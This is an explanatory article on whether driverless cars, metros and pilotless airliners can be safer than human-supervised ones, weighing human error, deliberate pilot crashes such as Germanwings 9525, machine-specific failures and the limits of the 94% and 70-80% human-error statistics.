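# Can machines be safer than human-supervised systems when no person can take over? The case of aircraft and cars

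## What does it mean to run a vehicle with no human to fall back on?

Automation in transport transfers driving, flying or train control from a person to a machine. In most vehicles the transfer is incomplete. An autopilot flies an airliner for hours while two pilots sit at the controls, and many new cars steer and brake themselves while the driver watches the road. Metro trains in several dozen cities and driverless taxis in parts of the United States and China make up a smaller group that runs with nobody on board who could take over.

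Aviation has clear cases for and against removing the human fallback. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines at a height that no cockpit checklist covered. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Removing the pilots would have prevented the Germanwings crash, but on Flight 1549 a machine would have had to work out by itself that it could land on the river.

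### Who takes over

Engineers say a machine has a human in the loop when a person acts, approves or can take over while it works. The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over when the main system cannot continue. In an ordinary car, this is the driver, and in an airliner, it is the crew.

For road vehicles, the vocabulary comes from SAE International's standard *J3016* (2021), which grades driving automation from Level 0, with none, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a person can. The standard calls for a fallback when the system or vehicle fails, or when conditions fall outside those the system was designed for. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether a person or the system must then respond.

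At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches constantly and must correct it immediately. These systems are commonly called driver assistance, but the 2021 standard calls them partial driving automation and reserves "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system steers or controls speed but not both. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions. The driver may stop supervising but has to respond to an alert, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after giving one. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system is its own fallback. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, illustrates the difference between Levels 3 and 4 with a breakdown on a bridge that has no hard shoulder. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself on an ordinary road but may need its driver on the bridge. A Level 4 car has to reach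 a low-risk state in both places, even if that means stopping in its lane.

SAE International also lets manufacturers block any takeover by the occupants of a Level 4 car "in order to reduce crash risk". The standard therefore already reflects the idea that a person's intervention can do more harm than good.

A level describes what each party is supposed to do, which may differ from what happens. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition of J3016, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. Level 2 therefore gives someone a duty to watch the road but doesn't ensure that they do.

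At Levels 3 and 4, the system may drive only within its operating domain, which is a set of permitted places, speeds, weather and road types. One of SAE's examples is a lorry that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre along a fixed route in daylight. Another is a vehicle that never leaves a military base or exceeds 25 miles an hour. A narrow domain excludes most edge cases, which are situations too rare for engineers to have covered well in design, training or testing. It cannot exclude all of them, because unannounced roadworks and strange objects also turn up inside the domain.

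When a driverless vehicle cannot go on, it makes a safe stop. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. In one example from the SAE standard, a driverless car in a city centre has a system failure, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

Remote staff can sometimes help a stopped vehicle continue its trip. In remote assistance, they supply information or suggest a path, and the vehicle still does all the driving. In SAE's example, a car stops before an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Someone who steers or brakes from a distance is doing remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation. Remote assistance has become a distinct enough job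 that AVSC (2026), an industry consortium, has published guidance on training and assessing the people who do it.

The safe stop and the remote assistant both depend on the vehicle detecting that something is wrong. A car can stop or request help when it cannot identify a bag in the road, but it will do neither if it mistakes a concrete block for an empty bag. A driver on board might have noticed the error. For a driverless vehicle, the rare cases that the system misclassifies are therefore more dangerous than those it detects it cannot classify.

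### The risk balance

Suppose that a fleet makes the same journeys twice, once with a person who can take over and once without. Some harm happens both times, because neither the person nor the machine could have prevented it, or because both would have made the same mistake. Call that harm c. With the person in place, total harm is c + e + d, where e is harm from human mistakes that the machine would avoid and d is harm from deliberate crashes, meaning crashes that the person at the controls intends. Without the person, total harm is c + s + n, where s is harm from situations that people now rescue and the machine would not, and n is harm from failures that only the machine makes. The c cancels. Removing the person lowers total harm when

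e + d > s + n

All four terms have to be in the same unit, such as deaths per ten million flights or injuries per million miles. The figures below are invented only to show the arithmetic.

| Term | What it counts | Invented case A | Invented case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | Human mistakes the machine would avoid | 6 | 6 |
| d | Deliberate crashes | 3 | 3 |
| s | Rescues the machine would not make | 5 | 8 |
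| n | Failures only the machine makes | 2 | 2 |
| (s + n) − (e + d) | Change in deaths per ten million flights | −2 | +1 |

In case A, removing the pilots prevents nine deaths and causes seven, saving two lives for every ten million flights. In case B, it prevents nine and causes ten, for a net loss of one life. Only s differs between the two cases, and it is the hardest of the four quantities to measure. Crashes are investigated, but a crew's rescue may leave no trace except a late arrival. Even a full count of rescues would not give s, because s includes only the flights that the machine would have lost.

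The difficulty with n is that many machines can fail together. A common fault is a flaw present in every copy of a system, so many vehicles can fail in the same way, perhaps in the same week. An n of 2 could mean two deaths in every ten million flights, or one disaster in a billion flights that kills 200 people. In the second case, the recorded n would be zero until the disaster happened.

The size of e depends on whom the machine replaces. A drunk driver adds a lot to it, and a sober driver with good automatic brakes adds much less. A machine could therefore be much safer than motorists in general, but only slightly safer than an alert person supervising the same machine, or no safer at all.

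### Vehicles that can stop and vehicles that cannot

The answer depends on the vehicle, mainly because some vehicles can stop more easily than others. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour can stop within a few seconds. Its system only has to detect that it cannot classify an obstacle and then brake, so a situation that would have called for judgement causes a delay instead.

An aircraft in flight has no stable, stopped condition to go to. The nearest equivalent is a landing, which requires choosing a suitable surface within reach and controlling the aircraft all the way down. A twin-engine airliner crossing an ocean can be three hours from an airport. If something broke there, a pilotless system would have to keep flying with the fault for those three hours, in a state that its designers may never have simulated. In a car, s consists mostly of cases that the system misreads, but in an aircraft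 it also includes every case that the system detects correctly and cannot solve.

Stopping can also cause harm. A car stopped in a fast lane endangers the traffic behind it. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. If a patient dies because an ambulance could not get past, the death belongs in n, although a crash rate would not include it.

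Driverless metros combine the ability to stop with a closed operating domain. At the end of 2020, 48 cities had 80 lines on which trains ran without operating staff on board, covering more than 1,350 kilometres of track, according to *Automated metros*, a page from the international association of public transport (UITP). The trains keep to their own rails, and most of the newer stations have platform doors between the passengers and the track, so few unexpected obstacles can get in front of a train. In its brief *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019), UITP claims "no fatalities in over 35 years" of fully automated operation.

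That figure comes from UITP, the body that represents the operators. UITP does not define which deaths it covers or give a comparable rate for lines with drivers. The figure is believable if it covers only collisions between trains, but doubtful if it covers every death on the track, since UITP claims only that track barriers minimise suicides.

The brief also describes what metros lose without a driver. A driver can keep a train with a minor fault running through the day, but a driverless line has to withdraw it, so maintenance must improve. The operator still needs trained staff who can deal with complex problems in the very rare event that the whole system fails. Metro companies have dealt with this partly by building walls around the track and partly by moving staff elsewhere. A taxi in city traffic cannot use either remedy on the same scale, and an aircraft in trouble over the sea has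 only what is on board and whatever help can reach it by radio.

### Who argues what

Developers of driverless cars emphasize e. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in comparable places. Waymo did the analysis itself, but used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and the benchmark covers only surface streets. This comparison has an advantage over estimating the four terms separately because it captures their combined effect, including any failures peculiar to the machine that have occurred so far. It cannot account for a common fault that has not yet occurred, and it does not compare the driverless car with the same car under an attentive supervisor.

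Pilots' unions emphasize s. In *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*, Ambrosi (2024), president of the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 78,000 pilots in the United States and Canada, objects to work at Airbus and Dassault on airliners that one pilot could fly. He points to Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, whose crew landed safely after a door plug blew out in flight, and to a FedEx crew who avoided a collision with a Southwest Airlines jet in dense fog over Austin. He argues that two pilots working together averted disaster in both cases and in "hundreds of others just like them". However, he gives no count of these cases, his members' jobs are at stake, and neither incident shows whether a well-designed machine would have lost the aircraft. Ambrosi also argues, regarding n, that automated systems can fail or be hacked.

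Regulators have to turn this balance into a standard that systems must meet. From July 2027, China will require Level 3 and Level 4 systems to drive at least as safely as "a competent and attentive human driver", according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. That is a stricter test than e + d > s + n measured against existing traffic, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a machine could reduce total deaths and still fail it. American regulators first have to update existing rules. In a September 2026 strategy, summarised in Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, the US Department of Transportation acknowledged that many vehicle safety rules were written on the assumption of a human driver and committed to modernising them. In June 2026, China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* reported the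 formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, question whether automation ever fully removes people from the system. Stene (2018), in a paper on railway accidents, asks how far automation and remote control remove the human factor, and what people can still contribute to safety in automated transport. Programmers, maintenance crews and remote assistants are still involved, and all of them can make mistakes. If a technician miscalibrates a sensor on a driverless car and the car then hits someone, the harm comes from human error, but it counts under n in the risk balance.

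## How many deaths do pilots cause on purpose, and would removing them end the threat?

Deliberate crashes, the d in the risk balance, are so rare that researchers have to collect them case by case. In *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (*Aerospace Medicine and Human Performance*, 2016), Kenedi and three colleagues found 65 suicides in which the pilot died alone, and 18 cases in which someone on board killed, or set out to kill, other people as well as himself. Pilots carried out 13 of the 18 cases and passengers five. Together, these cases caused 732 deaths.

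Six airline pilots account for 572 of the 732 deaths. The table combines Kenedi's list of their crashes with one from the *Final Report* (2016) on Germanwings Flight 9525 by BEA, the French accident investigation agency. In the last column, NTSB stands for the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator.

| Year | Airline | Deaths | Where the other pilot was | Official finding |
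|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Japan Airlines | 24 | In the cockpit, fighting for the controls | Captain's mental illness |
| 1994 | Royal Air Maroc | 44 | Accounts differ | Deliberate, according to BEA's list |
| 1997 | SilkAir | 104 | Had probably left the cockpit | Indonesia found no cause; the NTSB suspected the captain |
| 1999 | EgyptAir | 217 | Had left; the captain came back during the dive | Relief co-pilot's inputs, reason unknown |
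| 2013 | LAM (Mozambique) | 33 | Outside, knocking on the door | Early results pointed to intent |
| 2015 | Germanwings | 150 | Outside, knocking on the door | Deliberate |

In five of the six cases, by Kenedi's count, the pilot acted after a colleague had left him alone in the cockpit. That count is uncertain because accounts of the Moroccan crash differ. Kenedi says the co-pilot was locked out, while BEA says he was in the cockpit but unable to counter the captain. If BEA is right, the count is four of six, a figure that also appears once in Kenedi's discussion.

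Kenedi's team searched medical databases, Google, and the records of accident investigators and aviation authorities for cases up to 17 April 2015. They left out the attacks of 11 September 2001, other political or religious terrorism, and military suicide missions. They had to judge motives from incomplete files, and four of the 18 cases had no information on the perpetrator's background. The deaths in their case tables add up to 727, five fewer than the total they report.

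The recorded number of pilot suicides is a minimum, because investigators tend to call a crash a suicide only when the evidence is beyond dispute. In one study of 37 crashes that the NTSB had attributed to suicide, 51% of the pilots had left a note, compared with 15% to 38% of all people who kill themselves. If pilots write notes as often as anyone else, and if investigators recognise every case that has one, the true number of suicides is between 1.3 and 3.4 times the recorded number. Most of these crashes involved small private aircraft. Airliners carry recorders, which help investigators, although both recorders on the SilkAir jet stopped before its dive.

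### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 took off from Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders.

The aircraft levelled off at 38,000 feet at 9:27. At 9:30:08 the captain said he was leaving the cockpit and handed the radio to the co-pilot. The door opened 16 seconds later and closed behind him. At 9:30:53 the co-pilot changed the altitude setting on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value an A320 accepts. The engines went to idle and the aircraft began to descend. He raised the target speed, eventually to 350 knots, the highest he could select.

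Air traffic controllers called 11 times on three frequencies and French air defence called three times, but the co-pilot did not answer. At 9:34:31 a buzzer sounded in the cockpit for one second, signalling a normal request to enter. Four calls came from the cabin interphone. The voice recorder picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, from 9:39:30, violent blows. The automatic terrain warning sounded at 9:40:41. The aircraft hit the mountainside 25 seconds later with the autopilot still engaged, a little over ten minutes after the co-pilot had changed the setting.

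The cockpit door worked as its designers intended. After September 2001, regulators required doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. On this A320, a crew member outside could ask to come in by typing a code on a keypad. If the pilots had collapsed, the crew member could type a separate emergency code, which unlocked the door for five seconds if nobody inside reacted within 15 seconds. But anyone in the cockpit could override that code by moving a switch to LOCK, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do so again before the time ran out. The switch protects the pilots from an attacker who has learned the code, but it also lets one pilot keep everyone else out for the rest of the flight.

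Three years earlier, a locked cockpit door had kept out a captain who was unfit to fly. The JetBlue captain became incoherent on the way to Las Vegas and left the cockpit, and the first officer brought in an off-duty captain who was on board. When the original captain tried to get back in with his code, the first officer asked passengers over the loudspeaker to restrain him, and the flight landed safely in Amarillo, Texas. A door that any pilot could always open from outside would have let the original captain back in.

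The BEA considered fingerprint readers, a key for a pilot leaving the cockpit, and a toilet inside the secure area. It recommended no change to the door because it judged attacks from the cabin to be the greater threat.

### Crashes without an official answer

Three more airliner crashes may have been deliberate. The evidence is strongest for China Eastern Flight 5735, which fell from cruising altitude in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. On 1 May 2026 the NTSB released flight recorder data in response to a public records request. The broadcaster CNA reported that the data show that someone cut off fuel to both engines and that the aircraft went into a nosedive and rolled through 360 degrees. The fuel levers on a Boeing 737 lock in place, and a person has to pull them out to move them.

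Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told reporters that the control wheel had moved back and forth, as if one person were countering another. He considered this consistent with a struggle but not conclusive. The flight recorder lost power at 26,000 feet. The voice recorder kept running on a battery, but the NTSB released no transcript. Chinese authorities, who lead the inquiry, had not published a final report more than four years after the crash, though the international norm is about one year.

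Investigators have not established whether the crash of Air India Flight 171 was intentional. The Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to Reuters (2026), the preliminary report found that the fuel switches had moved to cutoff seconds after take-off. One pilot asked the other why he had cut the fuel, and the other denied doing so. The report did not identify which pilot asked, or explain why the switches moved.

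In mid-November 2026 the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the inquiry was in its final phase. The captain's father had asked the court for a separate, independent investigation. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reported that on 30 November the Federation of Indian Pilots asked investigators to examine an electrical failure on the same aircraft in January 2022, without claiming that the failure had caused the crash.

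Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared between Kuala Lumpur and Beijing in 2014 with 239 people on board. The disappearance remains unexplained, but Petersen (2025) classifies it as pilot suicide in *800 Lives Lost*, an article for AirlineRatings.com, because people widely believe that it was.

### Two rates

Petersen lists 23 fatal crashes of passenger airliners from 2014 to 2025. The Air India crash killed 260 people, including 19 on the ground, but her list gives 279, the number you get by counting those 19 twice. With that corrected, the list totals 2,487 deaths.

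Kenedi gives 18 million commercial flights in 1998 and more than 36.5 million in 2014. At 36.5 million a year, the 12 years would total 438 million flights. This is a rough figure because traffic collapsed during the pandemic and grew in most other years.

| Crashes counted as deliberate, 2014–2025 | Crashes per million flights | Deaths | Deaths per ten million flights | Share of listed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
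| Germanwings only (officially confirmed) | 0.002 | 150 | 3.4 | 6% |
| Germanwings and China Eastern | 0.005 | 282 | 6.4 | 11% |
| All four, with MH370 and Air India | 0.009 | 781 | 18 | 31% |

The shares are too high because Petersen's list is incomplete. It omits, for example, the Ukraine International airliner that Iranian forces shot down in 2020. If the true total were 1,000 deaths higher, the shares in the top and bottom rows would fall to about 4% and 22%. The rates are also uncertain because they rest on between one and four events. A single crash in 438 million flights is statistically compatible with an underlying rate more than five times as high. The choice of years matters too, because a count starting in 2013 would have included the 33 deaths on the Mozambican flight.

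The unresolved cases could decide the comparison. The first two invented examples in the risk balance used a d of 3 deaths per ten million flights, close to the confirmed rate here. In the second example, removing pilots added one death per ten million flights. With a d of 18, it would prevent 14.

Deliberate crashes also account for a larger share of airliner deaths than they used to, because other crashes have become rarer. Since 1945, airliner crashes of all kinds have killed between 224 and 2,429 people a year, according to Kenedi. Even if every year had been as safe as the safest one, the 572 deaths that airline pilots caused on purpose would be less than 4% of the total. In 2013, a year with few other crashes, the Mozambican flight accounted for 13% of airliner deaths.

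### Why accident statistics leave them out

Industry accident statistics often exclude deliberate crashes, partly because different authorities handle safety and security. Safety investigators look for faults in equipment, training or procedures that could cause another accident, while police and courts deal with intentional harm. In the Germanwings case, once the voice recording suggested a deliberate act, European law required BEA to give the relevant material to the judicial authorities. BEA was still allowed to continue its own investigation, and it did.

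Evidence is also harder to get. When the BEA looked for earlier cases, court proceedings blocked access to some of the medical information. Kenedi suggests that investigators are slow to make a finding of suicide partly because it has legal and financial consequences for families and airlines. Anyone who compares pilots with automation using only accident statistics will therefore count the pilots' mistakes but miss almost all of the deaths they cause on purpose.

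A similar dispute arises over driver suicides in road statistics. Kenedi cites a Swedish analysis of official figures, "All traffic related deaths are not 'fatalities'", that attributed 2.5% to 4.5% of fatal car crashes to suicide, and a Baltimore study that attributed 2% to 7% of 300 single-vehicle crashes to it. If a country counts suicides among its road deaths, the human death rate used as a benchmark for driverless cars is a few per cent higher. Driverless cars then get credit for preventing some deaths that would probably have happened in another way. If the country leaves suicides out, the benchmark also omits any passengers and other road users whom those drivers killed.

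Taxi companies cannot prevent many deaths from deliberate crashes by removing their drivers, because somebody who intends to crash will take a private car. Airlines are different because the person at the controls is their employee and has passengers behind him. Kenedi briefly searched for comparable cases among commercial bus drivers and found one study of suicide and none of murder-suicide.

### What could stop a pilot without removing pilots

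If other safeguards can prevent most deliberate crashes, removing the pilots gains less, and an airliner without pilots should be compared with one that has both pilots and those safeguards. The main possible safeguards are better mental-health care, a second person in the cockpit and automation that refuses a fatal command.

The Germanwings co-pilot had recovered from severe depression in 2009 and flew under a medical waiver that a relapse would have cancelled. From December 2014 he saw several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one suspected psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. None of them told the aviation authorities, and he did not give the airline all his sick notes. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, his insurance would have given him a single payment of €58,799 and nothing to replace his salary.

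BEA concluded that the pilot's fear of losing his licence had probably helped keep him silent. It recommended that airlines reduce the financial and career consequences of becoming unfit to fly, and that doctors follow up pilots with a history of mental illness more closely. It also cited the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, which let pilots fly on certain antidepressants under medical supervision. The idea is that a pilot who expects to keep his job is more likely to ask for help. Outside aviation, BEA cited the French nuclear industry, where workers who become unfit move to another post on the same salary.

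Such care would reach only some of these pilots. Of the 14 murder-suicides for which Kenedi had background information, only four involved reports of mental illness. Others involved disputes at work, broken relationships, debts or legal trouble, and he found no pattern that would identify dangerous pilots in advance. Drug and alcohol tests, which a European task force also recommended, would probably have missed these men, because alcohol or drugs played a part in none of the murder-suicides, though they did in nearly half of the solo suicides. Most of the specialists whom BEA consulted opposed in-depth psychiatric screening of every pilot, because sudden psychosis is rare and unpredictable and patients can hide it.

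Under aviation medicine's 1% rule, regulators accept a small risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. BEA argued that this reasoning fails when the incapacitated pilot is trying to crash, and suggested a limit of 0.01% for mental disorders that could lead a pilot to do so. It doubted that closer psychiatric checks would be enough to meet that limit.

The second safeguard to come into use was a cockpit staffing rule. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would come in. EASA's task force supported the rule in July 2015 and asked for a review after a year. A German government task force concluded that it increased safety, although pilots' and flight attendants'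 unions suggested abolishing it. In 2016 EASA left the decision to each airline's own risk assessment, and in 2017 the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule.

The record only partly supports the rule. One study of small aircraft found that the odds of suicide were about 35% lower when a second person was on board, but that may be because pilots who plan to die prefer to fly alone. On the Japan Airlines flight, two colleagues wrestled with the captain and 147 people survived. On the EgyptAir flight, the captain returned, pulled on the controls and asked the co-pilot to pull with him, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down. Everyone on the China Eastern flight died, even though a second person also fought for the controls, if Guzzetti's reading of the data is right.

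A flight attendant could not be expected to win such a struggle, but could open the door for a locked-out pilot like the Germanwings captain. BEA also thought that another person's presence might break a suicidal pilot's concentration. The objection is that the rule lets more people into the cockpit, and flight attendants have less thorough medical checks than pilots. Kenedi notes that on some aircraft the attendant would sit behind the pilot, within reach of an axe. EASA knew of no incident in which a flight attendant in the cockpit had caused harm. The rule would be hard to keep in an airliner designed for a single pilot.

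Automation could reject a command that will destroy the aircraft. On the Germanwings flight, the autopilot accepted a target altitude of 100 feet over the Alps, and the terrain warning sounded but did not change the flight path. A system that rejected the setting, or climbed when the warning sounded, would have blocked the co-pilot's method. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he had also selected 100 feet several times while alone in the cockpit, possibly as a rehearsal. French radar stations received the setting, but controllers' screens did not yet display it.

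The other cases are harder for a machine to block. The Moroccan and Egyptian pilots flew by hand, so protection would have to cover the pilot's own controls as well as the autopilot. The Japan Airlines captain acted at 164 feet on final approach, leaving almost no time to correct it. Blocking a command to cut fuel to both engines might have helped on the China Eastern flight. But after a double engine failure, pilots move the same controls to cutoff and back to restart the engines, so a simple block could stop them from saving the aircraft.

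A machine that can overrule pilots can also be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, the same faulty software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft against their crews' efforts, and the crashes killed 346 people. That is more than twice the deaths in the one confirmed deliberate crash from 2014 to 2025, but less than half the deaths in all four suspected ones. Any system built to refuse commands would also be at risk from a flaw shared by a whole fleet.

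### Where the threat could go

With nobody at the controls, d falls to zero by definition, but other deliberate harm remains possible. Passengers committed five of the 18 murder-suicides Kenedi counted, killing about 130 people, including themselves. One passenger probably carried a bomb, which would be as dangerous on an aircraft without pilots. Others shot or stabbed the crew. In 1987 an airline employee shot his supervisor and both pilots on a Pacific Southwest Airlines flight, and 43 people died. Without a cockpit, an attacker like him would have no pilots to attack and no controls to seize. The same is true of the September 2001 hijackers. Kenedi's count excludes them, so it understates the harm that removing the cockpit could prevent.

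An airliner without pilots would still depend on people. Ground staff would choose its route and respond to faults, technicians would maintain it, and engineers would change its software. Aviation workers who weren't pilots have crashed aircraft before. In 1979, a mechanic who had recently lost his job stole a military transport plane in Colombia and crashed it into a residential area. In a pilotless system, the greatest insider threat would come from people who could send commands to aircraft in flight.

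Moving pilots to the ground would allow some protections that a cockpit lacks. An airline could require two people in different rooms to approve a dangerous command, and a supervisor could walk in if one of them behaved strangely. A suicidal employee would also have less reason to use an aircraft, because he would not be on board. This would probably prevent the cases in which a pilot mainly wants to die and takes the passengers with him, but it would do little to stop someone who mainly wants to kill, and it would make the act easier for anyone who hopes to survive it.

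A pilot can crash only the aircraft he is flying, but a hacker who gained control of the command link or the software updates might reach many aircraft at once, without needing a job at the airline. Suppose that one such attack brought down 100 airliners with 150 people on each, killing 15,000. The confirmed deliberate crash of 2014–2025 averages 12.5 deaths a year over that period. Attacks of this size would cause fewer deaths on average only if they happened less than once in 1,200 years, or less than about once in 230 years if all four suspected crashes are counted. The figure of 100 aircraft is hypothetical, and nobody has a sound estimate of how likely such an attack is, but the comparison depends heavily on how many aircraft a single intruder could control.

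Engineers can reduce that number by giving each aircraft its own access keys, sending new software to a few aircraft before the rest, and letting each aircraft reject any command that would fly it into terrain, whoever sends it. Letting people on the ground take control from a suicidal pilot would prevent a repeat of Flight 9525 without removing pilots, but it is harder. It would need a radio link that could overrule the cockpit, and anyone who broke into that link could overrule every pilot in the fleet.

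## How much of the harm from human error would a machine remove?

Ordinary mistakes kill far more people than deliberate crashes. The mistakes a machine would avoid make up e in the risk balance. Advocates of automation usually estimate e from the claims that human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents and that drivers cause 94% of car crashes. The second claim misstates a finding by the US road regulator. Both figures describe accidents that happened with a person at the controls, but e also depends on what a machine would have done in that person's place.

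### The 70 to 80% figure

Wilson (2016), in the Flight Safety Foundation article *Inadvertent Errors*, writes that flight crew error "has been implicated" in 70 to 80% of civilian and military aircraft accidents, depending on the sector. On the role of pilots, he cites a 2001 report by Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell for the US aviation regulator. Holbrook and Null, in the NASA research poster *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, put the figure at "up to 80%", citing a 2003 book by Wiegmann and Shappell and a magazine article about US Navy crews. The commonly cited figure is therefore a range that covers many kinds of flying, and writers mostly take it from one another.

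"Implicated" is also a broad term. An accident can count if the crew's mistake was one of several things that went wrong, even if a mechanical failure came first.

Holbrook and Null object mainly that the figure leaves out what pilots do to keep flights safe. Investigators study accidents, so researchers know a lot about how pilots fail but little about this work, although crews deal with malfunctions on many ordinary flights. Engineers who have only error data may design out the pilot's ability to step in. As an example, the poster quotes a 2016 Uber paper on air taxis that treated full autonomy as the safest state to reach. The objection is a good reason to measure s, but it does not show that s is large.

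### The 94% figure

The road figure comes from a single source, the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). From July 2005 to December 2007, researchers for NHTSA examined the evidence at crash scenes across the United States and talked to drivers and witnesses before the police had cleared the road. The report used 5,471 of these crashes, all of which happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, brought an emergency medical crew to the scene and left at least one light passenger vehicle needing a tow. NHTSA weighted the sample to represent about 2.19 million crashes.

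For each crash, the researchers normally chose one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), the short note from which the 94% comes, gives the results:

| Critical reason assigned to | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Driver | 94% (±2.2) |
| Vehicle | 2% (±0.7) |
| Environment, such as ice or glare | 2% (±1.3) |
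| Unknown | 2% (±1.4) |

According to the note, the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as an assignment of fault. It is often only the last in a chain of failures. The researchers did not inspect vehicles in detail and mostly recorded faults visible from outside, such as worn tyres, so the 2% for vehicles may be too low.

Assigning a single critical reason to a crash can leave out other causes. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a crash from the survey in which a woman was driving a 1993 Toyota Camry downhill round a bend in the rain, at close to the 40 mph limit. The car slid on standing water, crossed the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. The researchers assigned the critical reason to the vehicle, because the rear tyres had no tread left, and listed the wet road and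 travelling too fast for the conditions as associated factors. The crash is therefore among the 2% assigned to vehicles, although the driver's speed contributed to it. Likewise, a crash among the 94% assigned to drivers may have involved bad tyres or a bad road.

The warning has had little effect. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) still states that human error is "responsible for" an estimated 94% of serious crashes. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission, a state agency, uses the correct term, "critical reason", but says the chief motivation for automated vehicles is the need to eliminate driver errors.

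### Why the last mistake is not the same as a preventable crash

A person at the controls is usually the last defence against a crash, so the last failure before one is usually that person's. Suppose equipment goes wrong on 1,000 flights. The pilots cope on 990 and make a fatal mistake on the other ten, so human error plays a part in 100% of the accidents. A machine that copes on 980 flights would have 20 accidents, none of them due to pilot error, and a machine that copes on 995 would have five. The 100% figure is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict whether replacing the pilots would double the number of accidents or halve it.

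In the risk balance, e = h × p, where h is the harm from accidents that involve human error and p is the share of that harm that a machine would have avoided. The two famous percentages help to estimate h but give no information about p, s or n.

Air Illinois Flight 701, one of Wilson's examples, shows why p is hard to judge even for a single accident. In October 1983 the aircraft lost its left generator shortly after take-off. The first officer shut down the right generator by mistake and could not restore it. The captain flew on towards the destination instead of returning to the nearby airport, the crew lost control at night in cloud, and all ten people on board died. Automatic equipment could have isolated the correct generator, and a fixed rule could have sent the aircraft back. But a computer flying the aircraft would also have needed electricity, so its designers would have had to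 plan for the loss of both generators.

Machines might not have prevented the harm attributed to human error. The National Academies' *Driverless Motor Vehicles Not Yet Ready for Prime Time* draws this lesson for cars from decades of aviation automation, in which equipment has failed and met situations its designers did not anticipate.

### Sorting crashes by the driver's mistake

In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US motor insurers fund, tried to estimate p for cars. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went back to the NHTSA case files. Instead of one critical reason, they looked at all the driver-related factors in each crash and sorted them into five categories:

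- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction, poor visibility or noticing a hazard too late
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or what another driver would do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding, illegal manoeuvres or following too closely
- execution and performance, such as a wrong evasive manoeuvre or overcorrection
- incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then imagined that every vehicle drove itself, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. Such vehicles would avoid the crashes that involved only sensing and perceiving errors (23% of the total) and those that involved incapacitation (10%). The other 67% could remain if the machines otherwise drove like people. These remaining crashes involved planning and deciding factors (41% of all crashes), execution factors (23%) and predicting factors (17%). The shares overlap because one crash can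 involve several mistakes.

The industry replied that nobody intends to build such a car. PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), from a coalition of driverless-car companies and advocacy groups, said that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. It attributed 38% of crashes to those behaviours and concluded from the study's own data that 72% were avoidable.

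The two sides were using the same crashes with different assumptions. The table sets out the choices, using the shares that IIHS published.

| What the machine does | Crashes it could avoid |
|---|---|
| Sees every hazard and is never incapacitated | 33% |
| Also never speeds or makes an illegal manoeuvre | Up to 71% |
| Also never follows too closely or drives aggressively | 74% |
| Also never mispredicts, misjudges or mishandles anything | 94% |

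PAVE's 72% is one point higher than the second row because it started from 34%, the rounded figure in early news coverage. Both sums are generous because they count some crashes twice, since a driver can speed and make an illegal manoeuvre in the same crash, and because they assume that removing one mistake prevents a crash even when there were others. PAVE also described the IIHS estimate as a share of road deaths, although the study counted crashes.

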